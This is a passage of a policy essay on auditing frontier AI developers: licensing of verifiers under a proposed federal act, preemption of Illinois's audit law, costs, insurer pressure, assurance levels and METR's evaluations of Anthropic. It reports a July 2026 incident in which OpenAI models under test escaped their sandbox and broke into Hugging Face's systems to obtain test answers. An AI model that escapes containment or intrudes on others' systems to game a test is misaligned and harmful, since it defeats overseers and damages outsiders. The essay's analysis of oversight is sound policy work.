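Congress would leave the detail to the licensing process. Each applicant would submit a plan setting out its proposed benchmarks and methods and how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that every element of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. An IVO would lose its licence if technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified fell short, unless it had flagged the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. That exception gives IVOs a reason to report doubts early, though it may also lead them to report too many.

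An IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to issue a supplement. This deals fairly well with audit conclusions going out of date. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use.

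The consequences are less certain when safeguards are inadequate but disaster isn't imminent. The developer would have to describe its response to the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would give an opinion on that response. The bill sets no direct fine for rejecting the recommendations, although the Under Secretary's rules could require corrective action in some circumstances.

IVOs would be almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a small firm might refuse work that could expose it to billions of dollars in claims. But immunity also gives IVOs one less reason to be careful, which makes the threat of losing their licence more important.

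James Germer argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026) that even this would start too late. He calls for records made at the time of each decision and for truly independent verification. His point about records has force because Illinois and the federal bill would both make developers keep audit reports, but neither expressly requires them to log safety decisions as they make them. An auditor who arrives months later may have to rely on an account the company put together afterwards.

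### A start date tied to supply

The compliance audits would begin a year after the bill became law. The adequacy assessments would begin one year after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement", or 90 days after a company first counted as very large, whichever was later.

If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, for example, the licensing rules would be due by late December and large developers would have to hire compliance auditors by 1 July 2028. If the first suitable IVO received its licence on 1 October 2028, very large developers would have to hire one by 1 October 2029. The adequacy duty would never begin if no IVO qualified.

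This directly answers the worry that nobody would be competent to carry out a mandate. It also gives entrepreneurs a reason to prepare, because the first licence would create paying customers a year later. An applicant would still need money to live on until then, and the bill's independence rules would make it risky to take that money from AI companies.

The trigger has weaknesses. Licensing one IVO, even one that could take only one client, would start the one-year countdown for every very large developer. If no others appeared within the year, that IVO would have a monopoly. The bill doesn't suspend the duty if the only IVO later loses its licence. An Under Secretary who disliked the policy could also delay the duty indefinitely, because the bill sets a deadline for the rules but not for the first licence.

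The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the IVO market. It would count the licensed IVOs, compare their capacity with demand, look for barriers to entry and assess the IVOs' independence from AI companies. The first report would be due a year after enactment, possibly before any IVO had a licence, so Congress could learn of a shortage before the adequacy duty began. The GAO could recommend changes but not postpone anything itself.

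### Preemption of the Illinois law

A federal audit mandate could override SB 315, the only state one. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, lists SB 315 among the targeted laws, along with the California and New York laws.

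The bill doesn't define "new", which could lead to disputes in court. The word might cover only obligations that states create after the federal law passes, in which case Illinois's existing duty would survive, or it might cover any obligation that goes beyond the federal ones. The phrase "adopt or enforce" and the sponsors' summary both favour the second reading, which would displace the Illinois law. The sponsors could remove the ambiguity by deleting "new".

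Under that reading, a federal law could leave a period with no required audits. In the example above, preemption would take effect on 1 July 2027 and stop Illinois from enforcing its audit requirement in January 2028, but federal compliance audits would not have to begin until July 2028. Voluntary state programmes would probably survive, since Connecticut's pilot and California's SB 813 do not require developers to use a verifier.

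Supporters of preemption say developers shouldn't have to follow 50 different sets of rules. Skadden describes the Illinois act as part of an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. To avoid duplicate audits, the Illinois act also lets state officials designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter audit requirements. A developer that complies with that law then satisfies the Illinois act to that extent, and one that violates it also violates the Illinois act. Illinois therefore already allows for a national standard, at least for audits, so the case for preemption depends more on what other states might do next.

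An earlier federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, met opposition over the same question. Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years while requiring audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that the preemption clause could reach all three state laws on frontier developers.

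The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft. The bill partly meets both requests by limiting preemption to three subjects and letting the Commerce Secretary suspend dangerous models. But its preemption clause has no expiry date, whereas the draft's preemption would have ended after three years.

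The FRONTIER Act has six sponsors, three from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, and by September it had gone no further. Unless it becomes law within weeks, before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it and start over in committee. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members of the new Congress to seek heavier regulation but points out that their bills must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

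The executive branch might try to weaken state laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, which has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, opposes this. EPIC's argument concerns presidents and agencies, so it would not protect Illinois from a valid act of Congress.

The Illinois duty stands for now, and audit firms have to prepare for it although Congress may remove it. The similarity between the two texts reduces their risk, because a firm that builds a method for Illinois could use most of it for federal compliance audits, even if it had to wait a few extra months for clients.

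### How large a market Illinois creates

A rough estimate of the yearly market for audits under the Illinois mandate is the number of covered developers, times the audits each will need per year, times the price of an audit.

McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as companies the act is likely to affect. Adding xAI gives a low estimate of four companies. The middle estimate of seven allows for a few other large American technology companies, and the high estimate of twelve also allows for foreign developers. These are guesses, because companies don't always disclose how much computing power they use.

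Prices are even less certain, because nobody has yet done an audit under the act. The estimate assumes that a small audit takes two people six weeks, a medium one takes five people twelve weeks, and a large one takes fifteen people half a year. The hourly rates are also assumptions, and the last row assumes that a full-time auditor works 1,800 hours a year.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
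| Covered developers | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Audits per developer each year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hours per audit | 480 | 2,400 | 15,600 |
| Hourly rate | $300 | $400 | $500 |
| Price per audit | $144,000 | $960,000 | $7.8 million |
| Total market per year | $0.6 million | $6.7 million | $94 million |
| Full-time auditors needed | 1 | 9 | 104 |

The range is very wide, mostly because the act doesn't specify how deep an audit must go. In the middle case, the country's first audit mandate for frontier developers would employ about nine people. That might support two or three small specialist teams, perhaps inside larger firms, but it would hardly "jumpstart" a profession. Each client would also be very valuable to its auditor, since an auditor with three of the seven clients would lose a third of its Illinois income if one left.

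The fines look small beside these prices. A medium audit would cost a developer about as much as the maximum fine for a first refusal. If a thorough audit cost $7.8 million, refusing would be cheaper even with the $3 million fine for a repeat violation, unless the attorney general could show several violations at once. Large developers may comply anyway to protect their reputations, but the law would then rely on the same pressure as the voluntary market.

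The federal adequacy assessments would create more work. If five companies counted as very large and each needed ten assessors all year, the assessments would support 50 full-time jobs and, at $400 an hour, bring in about $36 million in annual fees. That is still a small industry, though it would offer steady work to people with scarce skills. Both mandates could have a larger indirect effect if customers began to expect the same reports from developers below the thresholds.

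### Private auditors or state inspectors

A legislature could require checks and hire government inspectors to do them, as cities do for restaurants, instead of leaving them to private firms. An inspector doesn't depend on the company for next year's fee and can't lose the job to a more lenient competitor. When inspectors fail, the public can also hold the politicians who oversee them responsible. That is harder when a private firm signs the report and, under the federal bill, is almost immune from lawsuits.

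The usual reply resembles Hadfield and Clark's case for private regulators. While methods are still being invented, several firms can try different ones, but a government inspectorate may settle on one procedure and defend it for years. The FRONTIER Act follows this reasoning by letting each IVO propose its own methods and making obsolete methods a ground for losing its licence. Private firms can also pay more for specialists AI companies are trying to hire.

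This is a good reason to let several groups experiment, but it doesn't show that all of them should be private. A government laboratory could also develop methods and publish them for everyone to use. The draft Great American AI Act would have given a permanent legal basis to CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI systems, according to DLA Piper. The workload may also be small enough for public inspectors. If the middle estimate is about right, one state office could employ everyone the Illinois audits require, provided it could match the salaries.

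Under the FRONTIER Act, private IVOs would make the assessments, but the Under Secretary could order another IVO to reproduce or validate their findings, and only the Secretary could suspend a model. This seems the better arrangement while assessment methods are changing, because officials could check an auditor they distrusted without doing every assessment themselves.

Illinois has no comparable check. Its emergency management agency doesn't license auditors and has no express power to repeat their work or demand their notes. But the state will charge large developers for the cost of administering the act. If legislators gave the agency those powers, the fees could pay for a few inspectors to repeat part of each audit.

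## The case against an audit requirement now

Opponents of an immediate audit requirement make two arguments. Software trade associations mostly say that lawmakers should wait until auditors have settled methods and a way to prove their competence. Others say that lawmakers needn't act at all, because customers and insurers will make audits a condition of doing business. The arguments are connected because somebody has to pay for audits while the methods mature, and demand from customers and insurers could give companies a reason to do so.

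### Why a mandate might be premature

The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026), whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, opposed California's SB 813 in a letter dated 25 August. The day before, legislators had removed a proposed state standards commission from the bill and made clear that developers did not have to hire a verifier. BSA still objected that the state would begin designating organizations as verifiers before deciding which uses of AI need outside verification or what an audit of them should examine. Auditors' methods vary with the system and the risk, and BSA feared that state approval would favour some methods before anyone knew which were best.

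BSA also doubted that the state could tell good verifiers from bad ones. SB 813 requires officials to consider an applicant's technical expertise and conflicts of interest, but it doesn't set a minimum level of experience or require accreditation or independently validated methods. Customers and courts may trust a state-designated verifier even if it doesn't deserve their trust. For instance, a hospital might skip its own test of a chatbot because a designated verifier had approved the product.

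The California Chamber of Commerce called the auditor register in AB 1405 premature. It also warned that the register would "breed distrust", Citizen Portal reported. The Chamber and three other groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a joint letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The Chamber wanted auditors to have professional credentials and a duty of confidentiality, and to face legal consequences for misconduct.

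The trade associations would rather leave standards to international bodies. TechNet, which represents technology companies, pointed to similar verification schemes in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that developers could face several technically incompatible sets of "best practices".

BSA supports laws that would require risk management programmes and impact assessments, rather than outside audits, for high-risk uses of AI. In an impact assessment, a company records how a system could harm people and what it is doing to prevent that. Companies already write such assessments under privacy laws, so they would not have to wait for a new profession of auditors to develop. However, companies would be checking themselves, and outsiders would have to rely on their word.

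BSA's letter lists OpenAI as a member. Fifteen days later, OpenAI endorsed both California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed them the same day, according to *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (Xinhua, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company had reconsidered some bills because of "the recent jump in capabilities", though it would still prefer federal rules. He also listed Illinois's SB 315 and proposed audits in Massachusetts among the measures OpenAI had supported, so its support extends to required audits.

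Most BSA members sell business software and probably don't train models large enough to fall under the Illinois law. They have more to fear from bills such as California's AB 1018, which would require outside audits of automated systems that help make important decisions about people. Such a mandate could cover a very large number of companies and many types of software, and the argument that audits are premature is much stronger against it than against a law aimed at a handful of frontier developers.

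### What the international standards offer

BSA points to SC 42, a joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC that has published more than 20 AI standards. Two of them are directly relevant to audits, although BSA mentions neither in its letter.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines a company uses to control its work on AI. A company that wants a certificate first decides which products and departments to include. It must then assess the risks and the effects of its systems on people, choose controls, keep records, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. The standard lists controls on subjects such as data quality and suppliers, but a company may leave some out if it explains why. An outside certifier reads the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate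 normally lasts three years, with a smaller check each year.

ISO/IEC 42006 followed in July 2025 and adds AI-specific requirements for certifiers to the general rules for certifying management systems, including what auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the audit time each client needs. The general rules already bar certifiers from advising companies on the systems they certify. Accreditation bodies such as UKAS can assess certifiers against these documents.

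A certificate doesn't establish that a model is safe. For a risk such as help with biological weapons, a certifier could confirm that somebody at the company was responsible for it, that staff had assessed it, and that managers acted when a procedure failed. But the certifier would not have to test the model, and the standard doesn't limit how much help the model may give.

A certificate also doesn't lapse when a company releases a new model. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025 and has released many models since.

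The two standards weaken the claim that nobody can judge an auditor's competence, at least for audits of management systems. They would even allow outside checks on the risk programmes and impact assessments that BSA favours. But they don't help an auditor decide whether a frontier developer's safeguards are good enough, and BSA is right that the methods for judging this are unsettled.

### Can methods mature without demand?

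The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025) had made much the same case a year earlier when it opposed AB 1405, arguing that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. It saw no guarantee that this would change by 2027, when that version of the bill would have taken effect. Legislators later moved the start of the register to 2029, but BSA still opposed the bill.

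Some of BSA's conditions are hard to meet in advance. BSA faulted SB 813 for not requiring verifiers to show a record of comparable engagements, but auditors can build such a record only if companies hire them. It also complained that AI auditors had no framework for professional conduct while opposing a bill that would have given them the beginnings of one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took the Chamber's similar complaints as evidence that California needed a framework for auditors.

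Opponents may have seen these bills as a first step towards compulsory audits. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, the Chamber and its allies said AB 1405 would impose a mandatory auditing regime, although the bill doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor.

Supporters of AB 1405 expected demand to bring in auditors. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy argued that new markets cause people "to pivot to fill the void", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). BSA could reply that ISO and IEC produced standards for companies and certifiers even though no American law required AI developers to be certified. This is good evidence that some methods can mature without a mandate. But customers may never pay for a method of judging catastrophic risk, even if they will pay for evidence of orderly management.

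Legislators could also require the more mature kind of audit first. A compliance audit like the one in Illinois can be done without settling how much risk is acceptable, and a shortage of auditors matters less when the law needs only about nine, the middle estimate. An immediate requirement for adequacy assessments would be harder to defend, and even the FRONTIER Act would delay those.

In 2024, Anthropic made its own version of the argument that it is too soon to require audits. It expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but said it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today" and wanted to learn by building a prototype. By June 2026, the Assembly committee noted, the company was calling for a law that would require developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of enactment. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's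 risk report, including any disagreement with its main conclusions. Meanwhile, the government would develop standards for evaluators and help fund them, so standards and audits would develop together. Anthropic's support is evidence that not all of the companies most affected think a requirement is premature. It doesn't settle whether the rules are wise, because large developers can afford them more easily than smaller rivals can.

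### How customers and card networks made checks hard to refuse

The stronger precedents for private pressure come from data security. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines how well a supplier protects the data and systems its customers rely on. No general US law requires these reports, but many software companies can't sell to large customers without one.

The practice spread as businesses moved their data to outside suppliers. A bank couldn't inspect every supplier's computers, so its security staff sent out long questionnaires. A supplier with hundreds of customers might have to answer hundreds of them, and customers still had to take the answers on trust. After the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants introduced SOC 2 around 2011, a supplier could pay for one examination and give every customer the same report. Purchasing departments began to ask for the report before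 signing a contract. Suppliers then asked their own suppliers for reports, since a weakness further down the chain could put their customers' data at risk.

This demand came partly from law. Banks and hospitals had legal duties to protect data and supervise suppliers, and regulators held them responsible for meeting those duties. They required SOC 2 reports from suppliers to help show that they had done so.

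Card networks used contracts more directly. In 2004 Visa, Mastercard and other networks combined their security rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The networks require the banks that process card payments to make merchants comply, which the banks do through their own contracts. The largest merchants must have a yearly assessment, usually by an outside assessor approved by a council that the networks founded, while smaller ones can often fill in a questionnaire instead. If a merchant fails to comply, the network can fine the merchant's bank, which usually passes the fine on to the merchant. The bank can eventually stop processing the merchant's card payments, which few merchants could survive.

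The networks had a good reason to enforce the standard. US law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorized credit card use to $50, so much of the cost of fraud fell on banks and merchants inside the card system. When Nevada later wrote PCI DSS into a statute, it could refer to a standard and a supply of assessors that private pressure had already produced.

### Whether AI insurers are doing the same

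Like the card networks, insurers could require audits, by refusing to cover a company until an auditor had examined its AI, much as boiler insurers inspected boilers in the nineteenth century. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, said that customers, insurers and investors might all push developers towards audits, and that insurers were "moving quickly" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*).

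Many insurers are moving away from covering AI. State regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, though Connecticut is also setting up a pilot to verify AI products. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

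Many of these exclusions use standard wording. Verisk, whose subsidiary writes policy forms for the industry, offers three endorsements for generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) from general liability policies. Another removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third removes cover for injury and damage caused by products and completed work. Roughly 82% of US property and casualty policies are based on the subsidiary's forms, according to Insurance Business' *Cyber re/insurance market hits new high as AI risks reshape coverage*, so the exclusions could spread fast.

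An insurer may file an exclusion without using it. AIG obtained permission to use one but said it had no current plans to do so, and a lawyer told Jergler in July that it might not be clear how widely exclusions were used until policies came up for renewal. By November, Lucas (2026) was reporting in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

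A smaller market does offer cover for AI. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, catalogued 14 products and endorsements that expressly cover AI, alongside six actual or expected sets of exclusions. They found that insurers divide AI risks by type. Some cover false outputs or declining accuracy, and others cover copyright claims or deepfakes. The study relied largely on insurers' public statements, so its count of covered risks is an upper bound.

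Some of these insurers do check their clients. CSIS reports that Munich Re has evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance, and that underwriters at Beazley ask about AI governance before offering cover. Beazley's questions are closer to the old security questionnaire than to an audit. In a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, 35% of respondents expected insurers to exclude AI, while 31% expected them to ask for robust AI governance at renewal. That 31% was the lowest figure among the six responses listed in Gallagher's *How is the insurance industry likely to respond to emerging AI-related exposures?*.

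In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, more than 90% saw a need for AI cover and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. But actual purchases appear to be low. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally, the founder of a company that supplies evidence to underwriters, as saying, "Most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies."

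Kenneally's business would benefit if insurers demanded more evidence, and several other prominent sources have similar interests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells up to $50 million of cover per client and writes standards for AI. It also reported that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents lies in policies whose premiums don't account for it, a finding covered in PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC and Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, have both donated to Brundage's institute, AVERI. Testudo, which insures companies against lawsuits over generative AI, is the source of a much-repeated figure that such lawsuits grew 978% in the US between 2021 and 2025. These figures may well be right, but the people describing a shortage of AI insurance and auditing often sell products or services that would fill it.

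Cyber insurance gives the argument mixed support. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. However, a 2025 study by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, which CSIS summarizes, found that insurers competed mainly on price and breadth of cover, and that they set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Both accounts can be true, because asking whether a client's staff log in with a second code is easier than judging the client's security as a whole, and a frontier developer's safeguards are harder still to judge.

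CSIS argues that insurers are withdrawing largely because they can't see how clients use AI or whether the controls clients describe exist. It recommends that governments license independent verification organizations and speed up work on standards that auditors can use. Advocates of private pressure expect insurers to create this kind of audit, but if CSIS is right, insurers are waiting for it.

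Premium discounts may not be enough to persuade frontier developers to get audited. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. If a developer paid 2% of that amount, or $6 million, in yearly premiums, a 16% discount would offset the cost of a $960,000 audit, the middle estimate for Illinois. A $7.8 million audit would cost more than the entire premium. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that hasn't been audited, but a rich developer can insure itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered doing so through captives, which are insurance companies owned by the businesses they cover.

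### Whether enterprise buyers have enough power

SOC 2 spread in a market where customers could often choose another supplier. Card networks had even more power over shops, because a shop that rejected their rules had few other ways to take payments. In frontier AI, sellers have more power than buyers because only a handful of companies offer the most capable models.

OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms, according to CSIS. Under such a limit, a company that paid $200,000 for a model over those twelve months and lost $5 million because of it could recover at most $200,000. Intellectual property claims are an exception, because the main developers protect their customers against them. Large businesses told researchers that they routinely accept terms from AI developers that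 they would refuse from other suppliers. Customers who can't negotiate a higher limit on liability will probably struggle to insist on a costly audit.

Buyers have more influence over the many companies that build products on AI models than over the developers of those models. A bank choosing between ten customer-service chatbots can reject the ones without a certificate. Pressure from buyers may therefore make SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates normal among sellers of AI products, while the developers of the underlying models remain free to refuse a deeper examination.

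### Harm to people outside the contract

An incident in July 2026 showed that an outsider harmed by an AI company may have little leverage over it. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in a sealed environment with their safeguards switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in search of the test answers. According to CSIS, Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. It asked for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had agreed to neither when CSIS published its paper. OpenAI's customers could not have prevented the break-in by asking for a better product, because the models were still being tested.

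Much of the recorded harm from AI also falls on outsiders. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deepfakes and copyright disputes were most prominent. People whose faces appear in deepfakes and authors whose books were used to train a model usually haven't bought anything from the developer.

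Defenders of private pressure can reasonably reply that victims can sue. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and an insurer or investor who expects another settlement of that size has a reason to demand better controls. Lawsuits can therefore make investors and insurers care about people who never signed a contract. This works best when victims can identify the developer, prove what caused the harm and collect the money.

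Liability and insurance could fail in a catastrophe. An attacker may hide which model helped, and the damage may exceed what the developer can pay. Illinois's threshold for catastrophic property damage is $1 billion, more than three times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. Insurers also worry that a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, and have been reducing cover for AI before any such event. Verisk confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, eleven days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

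The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed that governments require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as they do for nuclear plants. Private insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers, and they would stay in charge of the checks. But the requirement would need a statute, and governments might have to cover the largest losses because private insurers can't.

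## How far today's voluntary evaluations fall short of an audit

If an insurer or a legislature demands an audit, someone has to be able to carry it out. Outside evaluators are not yet doing audits by the five-part test, because no law requires a developer to commission an evaluation or attaches a consequence to a bad result. A statute could do both. It is harder to say whether evaluators have suitable criteria, enough qualified people and enough access to evidence, which they would also need before lawmakers could turn current practice into an audit by making it compulsory.

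### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, who founded the nonprofit institute AVERI, and 47 co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which range from a few weeks of testing to continuous inspection. Several of the co-authors work for organizations that might perform such audits, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

The levels are easiest to compare using the earlier example of a developer that promised to run biology tests on each new model and hold back any that scored above a set limit.

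An AAL-1 auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch off some safety filters, but sees few internal documents and takes most of the company's statements on trust. In the example, the auditor could run biology tests and report that the model stayed below the limit, but would have to trust the company's claim that its staff had run the tests they promised. Standard tests would probably expose an obvious danger but could miss an ability that only skilled questioning brings out.

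AAL-2 takes months at least and covers the company's practices as well as its systems. The auditor sees samples of the testing logs, records of safety decisions and unredacted safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. The auditor also interviews staff in several departments, repeats some of the company's tests and checks that customers are using the model that was tested. At this level, an auditor could confirm that the developer ran the biology tests and respected its limit for this release. The audit should reveal carelessness and cherry-picked results, but it could miss a secret model or a determined fraud.

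An AAL-3 audit lasts for years. The auditor can examine any model or decision, interview all relevant staff, and monitor training and releases as they happen. The auditor could also account for the company's computing power, which would rule out a large undisclosed training run and therefore a second model that had skipped the biology tests. Someone other than the developer pays, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. The main remaining danger is very sophisticated deception.

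At AAL-4, auditors assume the company may be cheating and has the money and skill to do it well. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, computers keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and whistleblowers can earn bounties. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Even then, a company might cheat undetected in a way no inspector had thought of.

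| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | When Brundage and colleagues thought it feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already, in early pilots |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with some investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

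The costs are loose guesses, and the dates for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon after January 2026.

Illinois's compliance audit requires something close to AAL-2, because the auditor has to find out whether a developer followed its own framework. An AAL-1 auditor would largely take the developer's word for that. The middle estimate for an Illinois audit, $960,000, is also close to the AAL-2 price. But AAL-2 auditors interview staff and test models, and the Illinois act doesn't expressly guarantee that auditors can do either.

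### What was missing at the start of 2026

Brundage and colleagues concluded that frontier auditing as they defined it did not exist at the end of 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They usually tested models and seldom examined how companies made safety decisions. Their reports described a system at one point in time, and companies often updated the system without letting evaluators look at it again. The best work reached AAL-1, and one of the first examples was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

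They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. To reach AAL-2, evaluators needed more standardized methods and better ways to protect developers' secrets. The higher levels depend on technology that is still immature. To be sure that a company has no hidden model, an auditor needs a trustworthy record of what the company's computers have done, and at AAL-4 the hardware itself has to help prove that the record is genuine. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute took part in a trial of secure hardware that lets an evaluator test a model while both sides keep their secrets, but the trial used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

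An accurate audit of one model can also give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this mistake "portfolio blindness", in which the auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier system elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. An audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered it.

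### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Evaluators gained much deeper access in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for a one-month pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access" to the company. The team's six members have company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

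METR's largest published assessment of Anthropic appeared on 5 November. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had invited METR to review internal data and interview staff. METR wanted to know whether the company was improving its models faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself. The work lasted eleven weeks and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied data on computing power, headcount, benchmarks and the use of AI. METR relies on donations and took no fee, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using a model.

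METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The report also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly what is missing, but they can't check the conclusion.

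The access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. Anthropic had said in a public risk report in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

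That threshold was the nearest thing to a standard in this work, and Anthropic had set it for itself. The evaluators also had no settled way to measure acceleration. Their main estimate, based on benchmark scores, was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, but other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If a law prohibited developers from more than doubling the pace of progress, two competent auditors could disagree about whether Anthropic had complied, even with the same evidence.

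In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with poorly chosen questions. The same finding from a statutory auditor could have given a regulator a reason to act, but METR could only publish it.

Evaluators can't always count on being able to publish. Another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), explains that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole document. The three METR evaluators had worked only from the company's internal report, before the new access arrangements. To Anthropic's credit, it made no redactions and the evaluators kept all their conclusions. But if Anthropic had blocked the review, readers would probably never have heard of it.

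### METR's investigation at OpenAI

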